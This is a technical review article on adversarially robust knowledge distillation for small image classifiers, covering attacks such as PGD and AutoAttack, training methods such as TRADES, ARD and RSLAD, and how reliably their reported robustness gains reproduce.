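# Adversarially robust knowledge distillation and the reproducibility of its reported gains

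## What robust distillation is for and the terms it uses

Robust distillation trains a small image classifier to resist adversarial perturbations, which are slight, deliberate changes to an image that make a classifier get it wrong. The small network, called the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a usually larger network, called the teacher, that already resists such changes. Papers also call it adversarial distillation or adversarial robustness distillation. It is useful because phones and cheap servers cannot run very large networks, and small networks trained for robustness without a teacher often perform much worse than the best large ones.

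### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image that carries such a perturbation. Ordinary training gives almost no protection against these images. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, in the normal way on the CIFAR-10 image set. It classified 94.75% of the test images correctly, but 0.0% after a 20-step attack had altered them.

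Results of this kind mean little without a limit on the attacker. The usual limit, or perturbation budget, is 8/255. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) therefore lets the attacker change every original value by up to 8 in either direction. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, but a value of 250 can rise only to 255, because the result must still be a valid image. In symbols, the perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any value and $\epsilon$ is the budget.

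A change of 8 steps out of 255 is hard to see but does a lot of damage, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed to the number of inputs. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, an attacker who shifts each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so at 8/255 the sum rises by about $96m$, as much as switching 96 inputs with average-size weights from zero to full brightness.

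Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for a one-step attack to work: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then move every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same idea in smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

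Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the correct label and $\alpha$ the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. PGD-20 takes 20 steps.

### Training against an attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

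$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training seeks the weights with the smallest average loss when every image carries the worst perturbation the budget allows. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch and then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary data. Mądry and colleagues used 7 PGD steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Danskin's theorem would justify this shortcut if the loss were smooth and PGD found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

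The other standard recipe is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from a split of the robust error into two parts. Some images the network gets wrong even without an attack. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a permitted perturbation can push them across. TRADES has a term for each part, in the form papers now commonly use:

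$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second term, which doesn't require a label, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$. It is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. TRADES therefore trains the model to classify the clean image correctly and to give nearly the same probabilities for any perturbed image within the budget.

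The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between the two aims. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, accuracy under a 20-step attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. The common choice for CIFAR-10 is 6, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, still uses it. Zhang and colleagues write the weight as $1/\lambda$, while Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, write it as $\lambda$, so "λ = 6" without a definition can mean a weight of 6 or of one sixth.

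### Why small networks gain less

A robust classifier can need a far more intricate decision boundary than an ordinary one, because it must separate the whole box of permitted perturbations around each image rather than just the images themselves. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the size of a tiny network for handwritten digits and widened a CIFAR-10 network tenfold, and found that larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss. Under PGD training, the lowest-capacity networks assigned every image the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate classifiers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls PGD training "useless" for low-capacity models.

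That is too strong for the small networks people actually distil onto. The usual students are ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. The usual teachers are WideResNets, whose names give depth and width: WRN-34-10 has 34 layers, ten times wider than the base design. Goldblum and colleagues counted their sizes and measured accuracy under PGD-20:

| Network | Parameters | Multiply-adds per image | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, TRADES | CIFAR-100, adversarial training |
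|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 46.2M | 13.3B | 45.75% | 56.61% | 28.36% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2M | 1.1B | 44.46% | – | – |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3M | 187M | 46.90% | 44.79% | 22.80% |

With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the MobileNetV2's robust accuracy is about a point higher than that of a network twenty times its size, though its clean accuracy is about four points lower. The larger network leads by nearly 12 points under TRADES and by more than 5 on the harder CIFAR-100. The students' robustness doesn't follow their size either. Under AutoAttack, a stricter test than PGD-20, Lee and Chung's TRADES baselines on CIFAR-10 reach 46.46% for ResNet-18 and 46.50% for MobileNetV2.

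The case for distillation is that the best teachers score much higher than these students. The strongest teacher Lee and Chung used, a WRN-94-16, scores 73.71% on the same test, 27 points above either student. Differences in training recipes and data, as well as size, contribute to the gap, but a practitioner who can only deploy the small network has good reason to try to close some of it.

### Soft labels and temperature

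Distillation predates its robust form and originally had nothing to do with attacks. An ordinary label marks one class as right and treats all the others as equally wrong. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks to match a teacher model's probabilities for all classes, now known as soft labels. In their example, a good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still many times the one it gives "carrot". Those ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained alone and 74 when it also matched a large network's soft labels, compared with 67 for the large network.

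Very small probabilities barely affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues flattened them. They divided the network's raw outputs, the logits $z_i$, by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a teacher looks at a picture of a cat and produces logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
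|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 |
| Probability at T = 5 | 0.491 | 0.329 | 0.180 |

A student with the teacher's last two logits swapped (5 for cat, 0 for dog, 3 for truck) has the same cross-entropy against the label "cat" as the teacher, 0.13. But the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's is 0.34 at T = 1 and 0.089 at T = 5, so it does penalize the mistake.

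The second figure is smaller because flatter distributions lie closer together. The gradients shrink as well, roughly as $1/T^2$, so the usual loss multiplies the KL term by $T^2$:

$$\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{teacher}_T\,\|\,\text{student}_T\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{student}, y)$$

In the example, the factor turns 0.089 into 2.2. It keeps the balance between soft and ordinary labels, set by $\alpha$, roughly steady when the temperature changes. A higher temperature does not always work better. Hinton and colleagues found little difference between temperatures above 8 when the student had 300 or more units per layer, but with only 30 units per layer, temperatures from 2.5 to 4 worked best.

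This loss does not involve perturbed images. Robust distillation adds the attack used in adversarial training and takes its targets from a robust teacher. This line of work began with Goldblum and colleagues' ARD, which trains the student on perturbed images to match the teacher's outputs on clean ones. Defensive distillation, an earlier defence that stronger attacks broke, is a different technique.

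### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of test images a network classifies correctly without an attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) defines robust accuracy as the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget. Nobody can compute that exactly for a realistic network. Every published robust accuracy is an upper bound that depends on the attack, since a better attack might succeed where that one failed. For example, Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% against 7 PGD steps and 45.8% against 20.

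PGD-20 is cheap and nearly every paper reports it. The stricter standard is AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as correct only if it survives all of them:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps. It halves its own step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
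- APGD-T uses the same scheme to push the image towards a chosen wrong class, and tries nine such classes. Its loss is a ratio of differences between logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves it unchanged.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

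The two losses matter because the cross-entropy gradient can vanish when a network is extremely confident, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.67% accuracy against APGD-CE but 41.16% against APGD-T. Croce and Hein ran the full set of attacks on 49 published non-random models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 points. Even sound models lose some accuracy, as with Zhang and colleagues' TRADES WideResNet, which falls from 56.61% under PGD-20 to 53.08% under the full set. AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), partly because its settings are fixed.

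Most robust distillation papers report results on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which have 32 × 32 pixel images, or on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 pixel images. Lee and Chung's TRADES baselines give a sense of the scale. They are averaged over three seeds (separate training runs with different random choices) and use ResNet-18 on the CIFAR sets and PreActResNet-18, a close variant, on Tiny-ImageNet.

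| Dataset | Classes | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82.70% | 48.81% | 46.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 53.37% | 25.12% | 22.32% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 42.06% | 17.15% | 13.33% |

### Robust overfitting, and two practical questions

Robust accuracy also depends on when training stops. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust test accuracy peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while the network keeps improving on perturbed training images. This pattern, called robust overfitting, lowered PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.8% at its best to 48.6% at the end of training. Lee and Chung measure it as the gap between a student's best and last PGD-20 accuracy on the test set.

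The same experiments weakened the well-known claim that TRADES, with a robust accuracy of 56.6%, was a large advance over plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues used plain adversarial training, kept the checkpoint (the saved weights) that performed best on the test set, and got 56.8%. Much of the apparent advance therefore came from when training stopped.

Anyone who works with robust distillation has to choose a teacher, an attack and a loss for training the student. They also have to judge how far to believe a paper that reports a gain of a point or two, because the choice of attack or checkpoint can change a score by more than that.

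## Training a student with the basic method

Training a robust student takes the least compute when it involves no attacks. Adversarial training is slow because it has to generate new attacks for every batch. If a student could become robust by learning from a robust teacher's outputs on ordinary images, only the teacher would need adversarial training, and any number of students could then be trained quickly. Goldblum and colleagues tried this first. It worked for one teacher but failed for others, so they developed ARD.

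These results are PGD-20 scores from 2019, before AutoAttack existed. They are still useful for comparing settings within the same experiments, but they are too outdated to serve as a baseline for new students.

### Distillation on clean images

In this version, the student learns to match the teacher's softened output on each clean training image. On CIFAR-10, Goldblum and colleagues used a temperature of 30 and set α to 1, so training the students used no labels. The ordinary ResNet-18 teacher was not robust, and both of its students scored 0.0% under attack. Results with robust teachers varied widely.

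| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher clean | Teacher PGD-20 | Student | Student clean | Student PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% | 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% | 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10, adversarial training | 84.41% | 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% | 5.46% |
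| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10, adversarial training | 59.90% | 28.36% | MobileNetV2 | 25.54% | 1.30% |

The ResNet-18 passed most of its robustness to a MobileNetV2 with a fifth of its parameters. The two WideResNets on CIFAR-10 were much worse teachers, although both were more robust than the ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, the student classified even clean images poorly. Giving the labels a weight of 0.05 raised its clean accuracy to 75.94%, but its robust accuracy fell to 0.02%.

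The student with 5.46% robust accuracy classifies 92.49% of clean images correctly, eight percentage points more than its own teacher and close to the 93.53% of a MobileNetV2 whose teacher had no robustness at all. This would make sense if the WideResNet's outputs on the training images were nearly the same as ordinary labels. A large network can fit its training set so well that it becomes confident on those images while remaining less confident on new ones, and the student is trained only on the training images.

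Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, found good evidence for this explanation. They distilled one ResNet-18 into another on clean CIFAR-10 images, using teachers from different points in a 200-epoch adversarial training run. The student's robust accuracy was nearly 40% with the teacher from epoch 20 but 0% with the teacher from epoch 200, although the later teacher was still robust. Late in training, the gap between the teacher's largest and second-largest logits had grown to look like an ordinary network's on training images but had stayed small on test images.

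Seguin and colleagues also tested with the first two attacks of AutoAttack, which are harder to withstand than PGD-20. With the teacher from epoch 40, the student scored 30.4% and the teacher 41.5%. A student can therefore learn robustness from a teacher using clean images alone, but even with a well-chosen teacher, it ends up about a quarter less robust than the teacher.

### The ARD procedure

ARD keeps the teacher's output on the clean image as the target, but shows the student an attacked image. The objective is

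$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta^t(x+\delta),\,T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S_\theta^t(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(S_\theta^t(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $S_\theta$ is the student with weights $\theta$ and $T$ is the teacher. The temperature is now a small $t$. For each batch, training goes as follows:

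1. Attack the student. Start from a random point within the budget and take 10 PGD steps that raise the cross-entropy between the student's output and the correct label. The teacher plays no part in this step.
2. Run the teacher on the clean images to get the soft labels.
3. Run the student on the attacked images and compute the KL divergence between its outputs and those soft labels, with both at temperature $t$.
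4. If α is below 1, run the student on the clean images too, and add the cross-entropy with the correct labels, weighted by 1 − α.
5. Update the student's weights. The teacher's weights never change.

For the cat picture in the temperature example, adversarial training pushes the student to assign probability 1 to "cat" everywhere within the budget, whereas ARD at a temperature of 1 pushes it towards 0.876 for cat, 0.118 for dog and 0.006 for truck. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes TRADES as self-distillation because the network acts as its own teacher.

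Goldblum and colleagues point out that one can compute the teacher's logits in advance and store them, because the target depends only on the clean image. Random crops and flips complicate this, since each altered copy of an image has its own logits. So Seguin and colleagues averaged the teacher's logits over several copies to give each image a single target.

Goldblum and colleagues give these settings:

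| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent, momentum 0.9, weight decay 2e-4 |
| Length | 200 epochs |
| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by 10 at epochs 100 and 150 |
| Temperature | 30 on CIFAR-10, 5 on CIFAR-100 |
| α | 1 on CIFAR-10, 0.93 on CIFAR-100 |
| Training attack | PGD, 10 steps of 2/255, budget 8/255, random start |
| Augmentation | Random crops and horizontal flips |

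With α at 1, the labels affect training only through the attack. A temperature of 30 flattens the cat example to 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, but the factor $t^2$ compensates for the flattening. As $t$ grows, the gradient of the first term with respect to the student's logit $z_i$ approaches $(z_i - v_i)/N$, where $v_i$ is the teacher's logit, $N$ is the number of classes, and both sets of logits have mean zero. This is the gradient of a squared error between logits, so at a temperature of 30, ARD comes close to training the student to copy the teacher's logits directly.

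Goldblum and colleagues do not give the batch size, the step size of the test attack or the number of seeds. Their objective also differs slightly from their written-out algorithm, because it applies the temperature to the student's output in the attack and the algorithm does not. They write the divergence with a comma, as above, which leaves its direction ambiguous.

### What ARD adds

The table compares MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-10. "Ordinary" teachers are networks trained without any attack.

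| Method | Teacher | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| TRADES | None | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| Clean-image distillation | WRN-34-10, TRADES | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| ARD | WRN-34-10, TRADES | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| ARD | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| ARD | MobileNetV2, adversarial training | 81.22% | 47.95% |
| ARD | ResNet-18, ordinary | 84.18% | 44.61% |
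| ARD | WRN-34-10, ordinary | 84.43% | 42.51% |

With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, ARD beats adversarial training by 3.5 points under attack and by 2 points on clean images. Distilling from the same teacher on clean images alone gave only 21.69% accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-100, ARD's gain under attack is larger, at 27.64% against 22.80% for adversarial training, with almost the same clean accuracy (55.47% against 55.62%). That student's accuracy under attack is within a point of its teacher's 28.36%.

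The rows for ordinary teachers show that a teacher with no robustness still produces a student with 44.61% robust accuracy, only 2.3 points below adversarial training. Most of an ARD student's robustness must therefore come from the attack in the training loop. The student is trained to give the same answer for every perturbation within the attack budget, which makes it robust even when the teacher supplying that answer is not. Replacing the ordinary ResNet-18 teacher with a robust one adds 5.6 points of robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 4.7 points.

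Using a more robust teacher improves the student surprisingly little. The TRADES WideResNet is 12 points more robust than the adversarially trained ResNet-18, but their students differ by 0.2 points.

Some students score higher than their teachers, such as the MobileNetV2 distilled from the robust ResNet-18, which scores 50.22% against the teacher's 44.46%. Goldblum and colleagues also distilled networks into new networks with the same architecture, which rules out a difference in architecture as the cause. ResNet-18 rose from 44.46% to 51.21%, and MobileNetV2 from 46.90% to 47.95%.

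Much of the jump for ResNet-18 probably comes from having a weak teacher. Zi and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 83.38% clean accuracy and 49.11% under a comparable PGD attack at its best checkpoint, while the teacher here reached only 76.54% and 44.46%. The student's lead over a teacher as strong as theirs would be about 2 points instead of nearly 7. No ARD student here came near the TRADES WideResNet's 56.61%.

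The teacher's checkpoint may also matter. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) found in self-distillation experiments that a teacher from its most robust epoch reduced the student's robust overfitting, while one from the end of training made it worse. Goldblum and colleagues do not say which checkpoint they used.

The gain also held under attacks other than PGD-20. With 1,000 PGD steps, the ARD student scored 49.98% against 46.51% for adversarial training, and with 100 random restarts of the 20-step attack, it scored 50.30% against 46.79%. Under DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, it scored 64.61% against 57.74%. All of these attacks follow gradients, so if the student's gradients were misleading, all of these results could overstate its robustness.

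### Which settings matter

The weight α matters far more than any other setting. In the table below, clean-image distillation uses the adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher, and ARD uses the TRADES WideResNet. The student is always a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10.

| α | Clean-image distillation, clean | Clean-image distillation, PGD-20 | ARD, clean | ARD, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 76.86% | 38.21% | 82.63% | 50.42% |
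| 0.99 | 82.93% | 28.36% | – | – |
| 0.95 | 91.58% | 9.65% | 84.70% | 46.28% |
| 0.90 | 92.34% | 7.96% | 86.58% | 41.16% |
| 0.70 | 92.33% | 7.54% | 90.57% | 25.18% |
| 0.50 | 92.14% | 2.73% | 83.00% | 13.09% |

When the student is trained without an attack, a label weight of just 0.01 lowers robust accuracy by 10 points, and a weight of 0.05 lowers it by three quarters. At 0.05, ARD loses only 4 points of robust accuracy and gains 2 points of clean accuracy, and it beats the TRADES-trained MobileNetV2 on both. At 0.10, ARD falls well below adversarial training.

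Seguin and colleagues' experiments suggest why labels reduce robustness so much in the clean-image case. When they kept each image's largest teacher logit and shuffled the rest, the student's robust accuracy dropped from 30.4% to 13.3%. When they also corrected the teacher's mistakes, which affected about a fifth of the training images, it dropped to 0.1%. The student evidently gets its robustness from the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes and from the teacher's errors, and an ordinary label contradicts both. The label term also has more weight than its coefficient suggests, because PyTorch's default averaging divides ARD's KL term by the number of classes, as Zi and colleagues point out in the notes to their code.

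Clean accuracy drops to 83.00% in the last ARD row, which looks like a misprint because it rises at every other step down in α. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi and colleagues, 2021) reports 91.65% clean accuracy and 20.73% under PGD-20 for ARD with the same kind of teacher and student and equal weights on the two terms. Clean-image distillation with equal weights reached 5.97% under PGD-20.

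The equal weights also make it harder to interpret their finding that clean-image distillation fails on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Under a budget of 0.003, less than half of 2/255, a ResNet-18 student of a robust ResNet-50 kept 1.5% accuracy, while the teacher kept 59.4%. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 2.0%, so no robustness had transferred. But a label weight of 0.5 nearly eliminates the transfer on CIFAR-10 too, so the weighting may be the cause rather than the dataset. ARD itself did not converge on ImageNet in their 50-epoch setting.

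Temperature matters much less. These are PGD-20 accuracies for the same two pairs of networks, with α at 1:

| Temperature | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-image distillation | 35.44% | – | 38.55% | 38.21% | 38.5% | 38.65% |
| ARD | 49.57% | 48.77% | 48.93% | 50.42% | 48.97% | – |

In clean-image distillation, students score about 3 points lower at a temperature of 1 than at temperatures of 10 or above, which all give similar results. The gap can be larger with an overconfident teacher. Seguin and colleagues found a 25-point difference between matching logits and matching probabilities when the teacher came from epoch 100.

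The ARD row shows no trend with temperature, and the headline result uses its best value, at temperature 30. Averaged over the other four temperatures, ARD's lead over adversarial training is 2.2 points instead of 3.5. Without repeated seeds, we can't tell whether 30 is a better temperature or scored highest by chance.

Augmentation helps clean-image distillation because it shows the student the teacher's behaviour at more points. Without it the student scored 32.05%, with flips 35.39%, with crops 37.31% and with both 38.21%. Adding images attacked against the teacher gave 38.33%, which is hardly worth the extra time. (The caption to these results names a WideResNet teacher, but the figures match the ResNet-18.)

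The number of attack steps in ARD training works as another dial between the two accuracies:

| Attack steps in training | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.28% | 83.38% | 82.63% |
| PGD-20 | 46.49% | 48.35% | 50.42% |

Four steps give nearly the same result as 10 steps with α at 0.95 but need fewer than half as many gradient computations, so Goldblum and colleagues recommend reducing the number of steps rather than lowering α.

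They also tried four changes to the loss and rejected all of them. A second KL term on clean images raised clean accuracy slightly but cut robust accuracy sharply. Cross-entropy with the label on the attacked image harmed robustness. Using the teacher's output on the attacked image as the target lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Attacking by maximising the KL divergence lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Later methods had more success changing the attack and the target.

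### Training time and Fast-ARD

ARD saves no time over adversarial training. Each attack step requires a forward and backward pass through the student, and these passes take up most of the training time. When Goldblum and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 with a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, adversarial training took 41.09 hours, ARD took 41.06 and clean-image distillation took 5.13.

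Fast-ARD reduces training time to that of clean-image distillation by using a technique from "free" adversarial training. It trains on each batch $m$ times in a row. Each time, one backward pass computes both the image gradient, which advances the attack by one step, and the weight gradient, which updates the student. The perturbation carries over from one repetition to the next. Training lasts 200/$m$ epochs to keep the total number of updates the same, and the learning rate drops at epochs 100/$m$ and 150/$m$.

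| Replays ($m$) | Free adversarial training, clean | Free adversarial training, PGD-20 | Fast-ARD, clean | Fast-ARD, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82.63% | 23.13% | 83.51% | 37.07% |
| 8 | 72.30% | 27.96% | 76.38% | 36.85% |

The runs took 5.15 and 5.10 hours. With four replays, a teacher adds 14 points, far more than in the slow version, but the student still ends up 13 points below full ARD. Goldblum and colleagues write that Fast-ARD also beats their most robust MobileNetV2 distilled on clean images. But in their own results, the clean-image student of the robust ResNet-18 scored 38.21%, slightly better than Fast-ARD, in the same training time. Fast-ARD does better only if the teacher has to be the TRADES WideResNet, whose clean-image student scored 21.69%.

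### ARD under AutoAttack

Other groups have since rerun ARD and measured it with AutoAttack. The newest rerun is in *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses ARD as a baseline for its own method. All the students below are MobileNetV2.

| Rerun | Dataset | Teacher | Adversarial training | TRADES | ARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 46.32% | 47.17% | 48.34% |
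| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 45.11% | 46.51% | 48.67% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 23.25% | 23.18% | 26.02% |
| Lee and Chung (2025) | CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16 | 41.54% | 46.50% | 41.24% |
| Lee and Chung (2025) | CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 41.54% | 46.50% | 41.47% |

With a teacher of the original size, the gain remains under the stricter test. ARD scores 2.0 and 3.6 points higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and 2.8 points higher on CIFAR-100. Its lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 is smaller, at 1.2 and 2.2 points. Even that lead is doubtful for ResNet-18 students, since Zi and colleagues measured 49.19% for ARD and 49.23% for TRADES.

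Lee and Chung use two much stronger teachers, the weaker of which scores 63.38% under AutoAttack, but ARD with these teachers does not improve on plain adversarial training. Both students score about 5 points lower than a MobileNetV2 trained using TRADES without a teacher.

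## Choosing the training attack and the target

ARD attacks the student by raising its cross-entropy with the correct label, then trains the student to match the teacher's output on the clean image. The attack can instead raise a loss that involves the teacher, and the target can be the teacher's output on the attacked image. Five later methods differ from ARD mainly in these two choices.

| Method | Loss the training attack maximises | Loss the student minimises |
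|---|---|---|
| ARD | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'), y)$ | $\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}(S^t(x'), T^t(x)) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S^t(x), y)$ |
| RSLAD | $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x))$ | $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x)) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x), T(x))$ |
| AKD | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'), y)$ | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'),\ \alpha T(x') + (1-\alpha) y)$ |
| AdaAD | $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x'))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x'))$ |
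| IAD | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'), y)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x)) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), S(x))$ |
| IGDM | Same as the method it extends | That method's loss $+\ \lambda D\big(S(x+\delta)-S(x-\delta),\ T(x+\delta)-T(x-\delta)\big)$ |

Here $x' = x+\delta$ is the attacked image. The commas in the KL terms leave the order of the arguments unspecified because it differs between papers.

### RSLAD: the teacher's clean output instead of labels

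RSLAD, short for Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation, uses no ground-truth labels. Its attack searches for the perturbed image on which the student's output is furthest from the teacher's output on the clean image. The student then learns to match that teacher output on both the clean and perturbed images, with weight α on the perturbed one.

Zi and colleagues compared older methods by what each trains the network's output to match. Plain adversarial training uses a label, TRADES uses the network's own output on the clean input, and ARD uses a teacher's output. Robustness tended to rise in that order, so they also used the teacher's soft labels in ARD's attack and clean term, which had still used ordinary labels.

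The soft labels have to come from a robust network. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with RSLAD scored 51.49% under AutoAttack when its labels came from a robust teacher, 47.88% when they were smoothed by a fixed formula, and 42.87% when they came from an ordinary teacher.

RSLAD costs little more than ARD. The target $T(x)$ does not depend on the perturbation, so the teacher runs once per batch and takes no part in the 10 attack steps. The temperature is 1. Robust accuracy rises with the weight on the attacked image until the two terms count equally, then levels off, with the best result at a ratio of 5 to 1. (The paper's main formula has $S(x)$ in the attack where it needs $S(x')$. As printed, the attack would have nothing to change.)

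Zi and colleagues also changed the attack and the loss separately. All four students below are ResNet-18s trained for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES WideResNet as teacher.

| Training attack | Training loss | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | ARD | 84.40% | 54.49% | 49.70% |
| RSLAD | ARD | 84.70% | 54.84% | 50.35% |
| ARD | RSLAD | 84.44% | 55.01% | 49.94% |
| RSLAD | RSLAD | 83.38% | 55.94% | 51.49% |

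The new attack and the new loss each do little alone, but together they add 1.8 points under AutoAttack. The attack helps more under AutoAttack, while the loss helps more under PGD-20.

### AKD and AdaAD: the teacher's output on the attacked image

Adversarial Knowledge Distillation (AKD) uses the same attack as ARD but a different target. In *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022) run the teacher on the attacked image and train the student to match a blend of the teacher's output and the label. They wanted to improve a network by distilling from a teacher of the same size, rather than to compress a large one.

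They give two reasons for the blend. Matching the teacher on attacked images pushes the student to reproduce the teacher's function where attacks happen, and the label makes up for the teacher's mistakes. A blended target also never gives one class all the probability, which discourages overconfidence. The blend requires one extra forward pass of the teacher per batch, and the targets can't be computed in advance because the attacked images change as the student changes.

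Using the teacher's output on an attacked image as the target is risky if the teacher is not robust, because that output may be badly wrong. With an ordinary ResNet-18 as teacher, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the student's AutoAttack accuracy from 44.63% to 39.80%. RSLAD uses the teacher only on clean images, and its student reached 46.11% with an ordinary teacher and no labels.

AdaAD (Adaptive Adversarial Distillation) uses the teacher's output on the attacked image both to choose the training attack and as the student's target. In *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues search for the permitted perturbation on which student and teacher disagree most, then train the student to reduce that disagreement. The full loss has an optional KL term on the clean image, but they set its weight to zero in their experiments.

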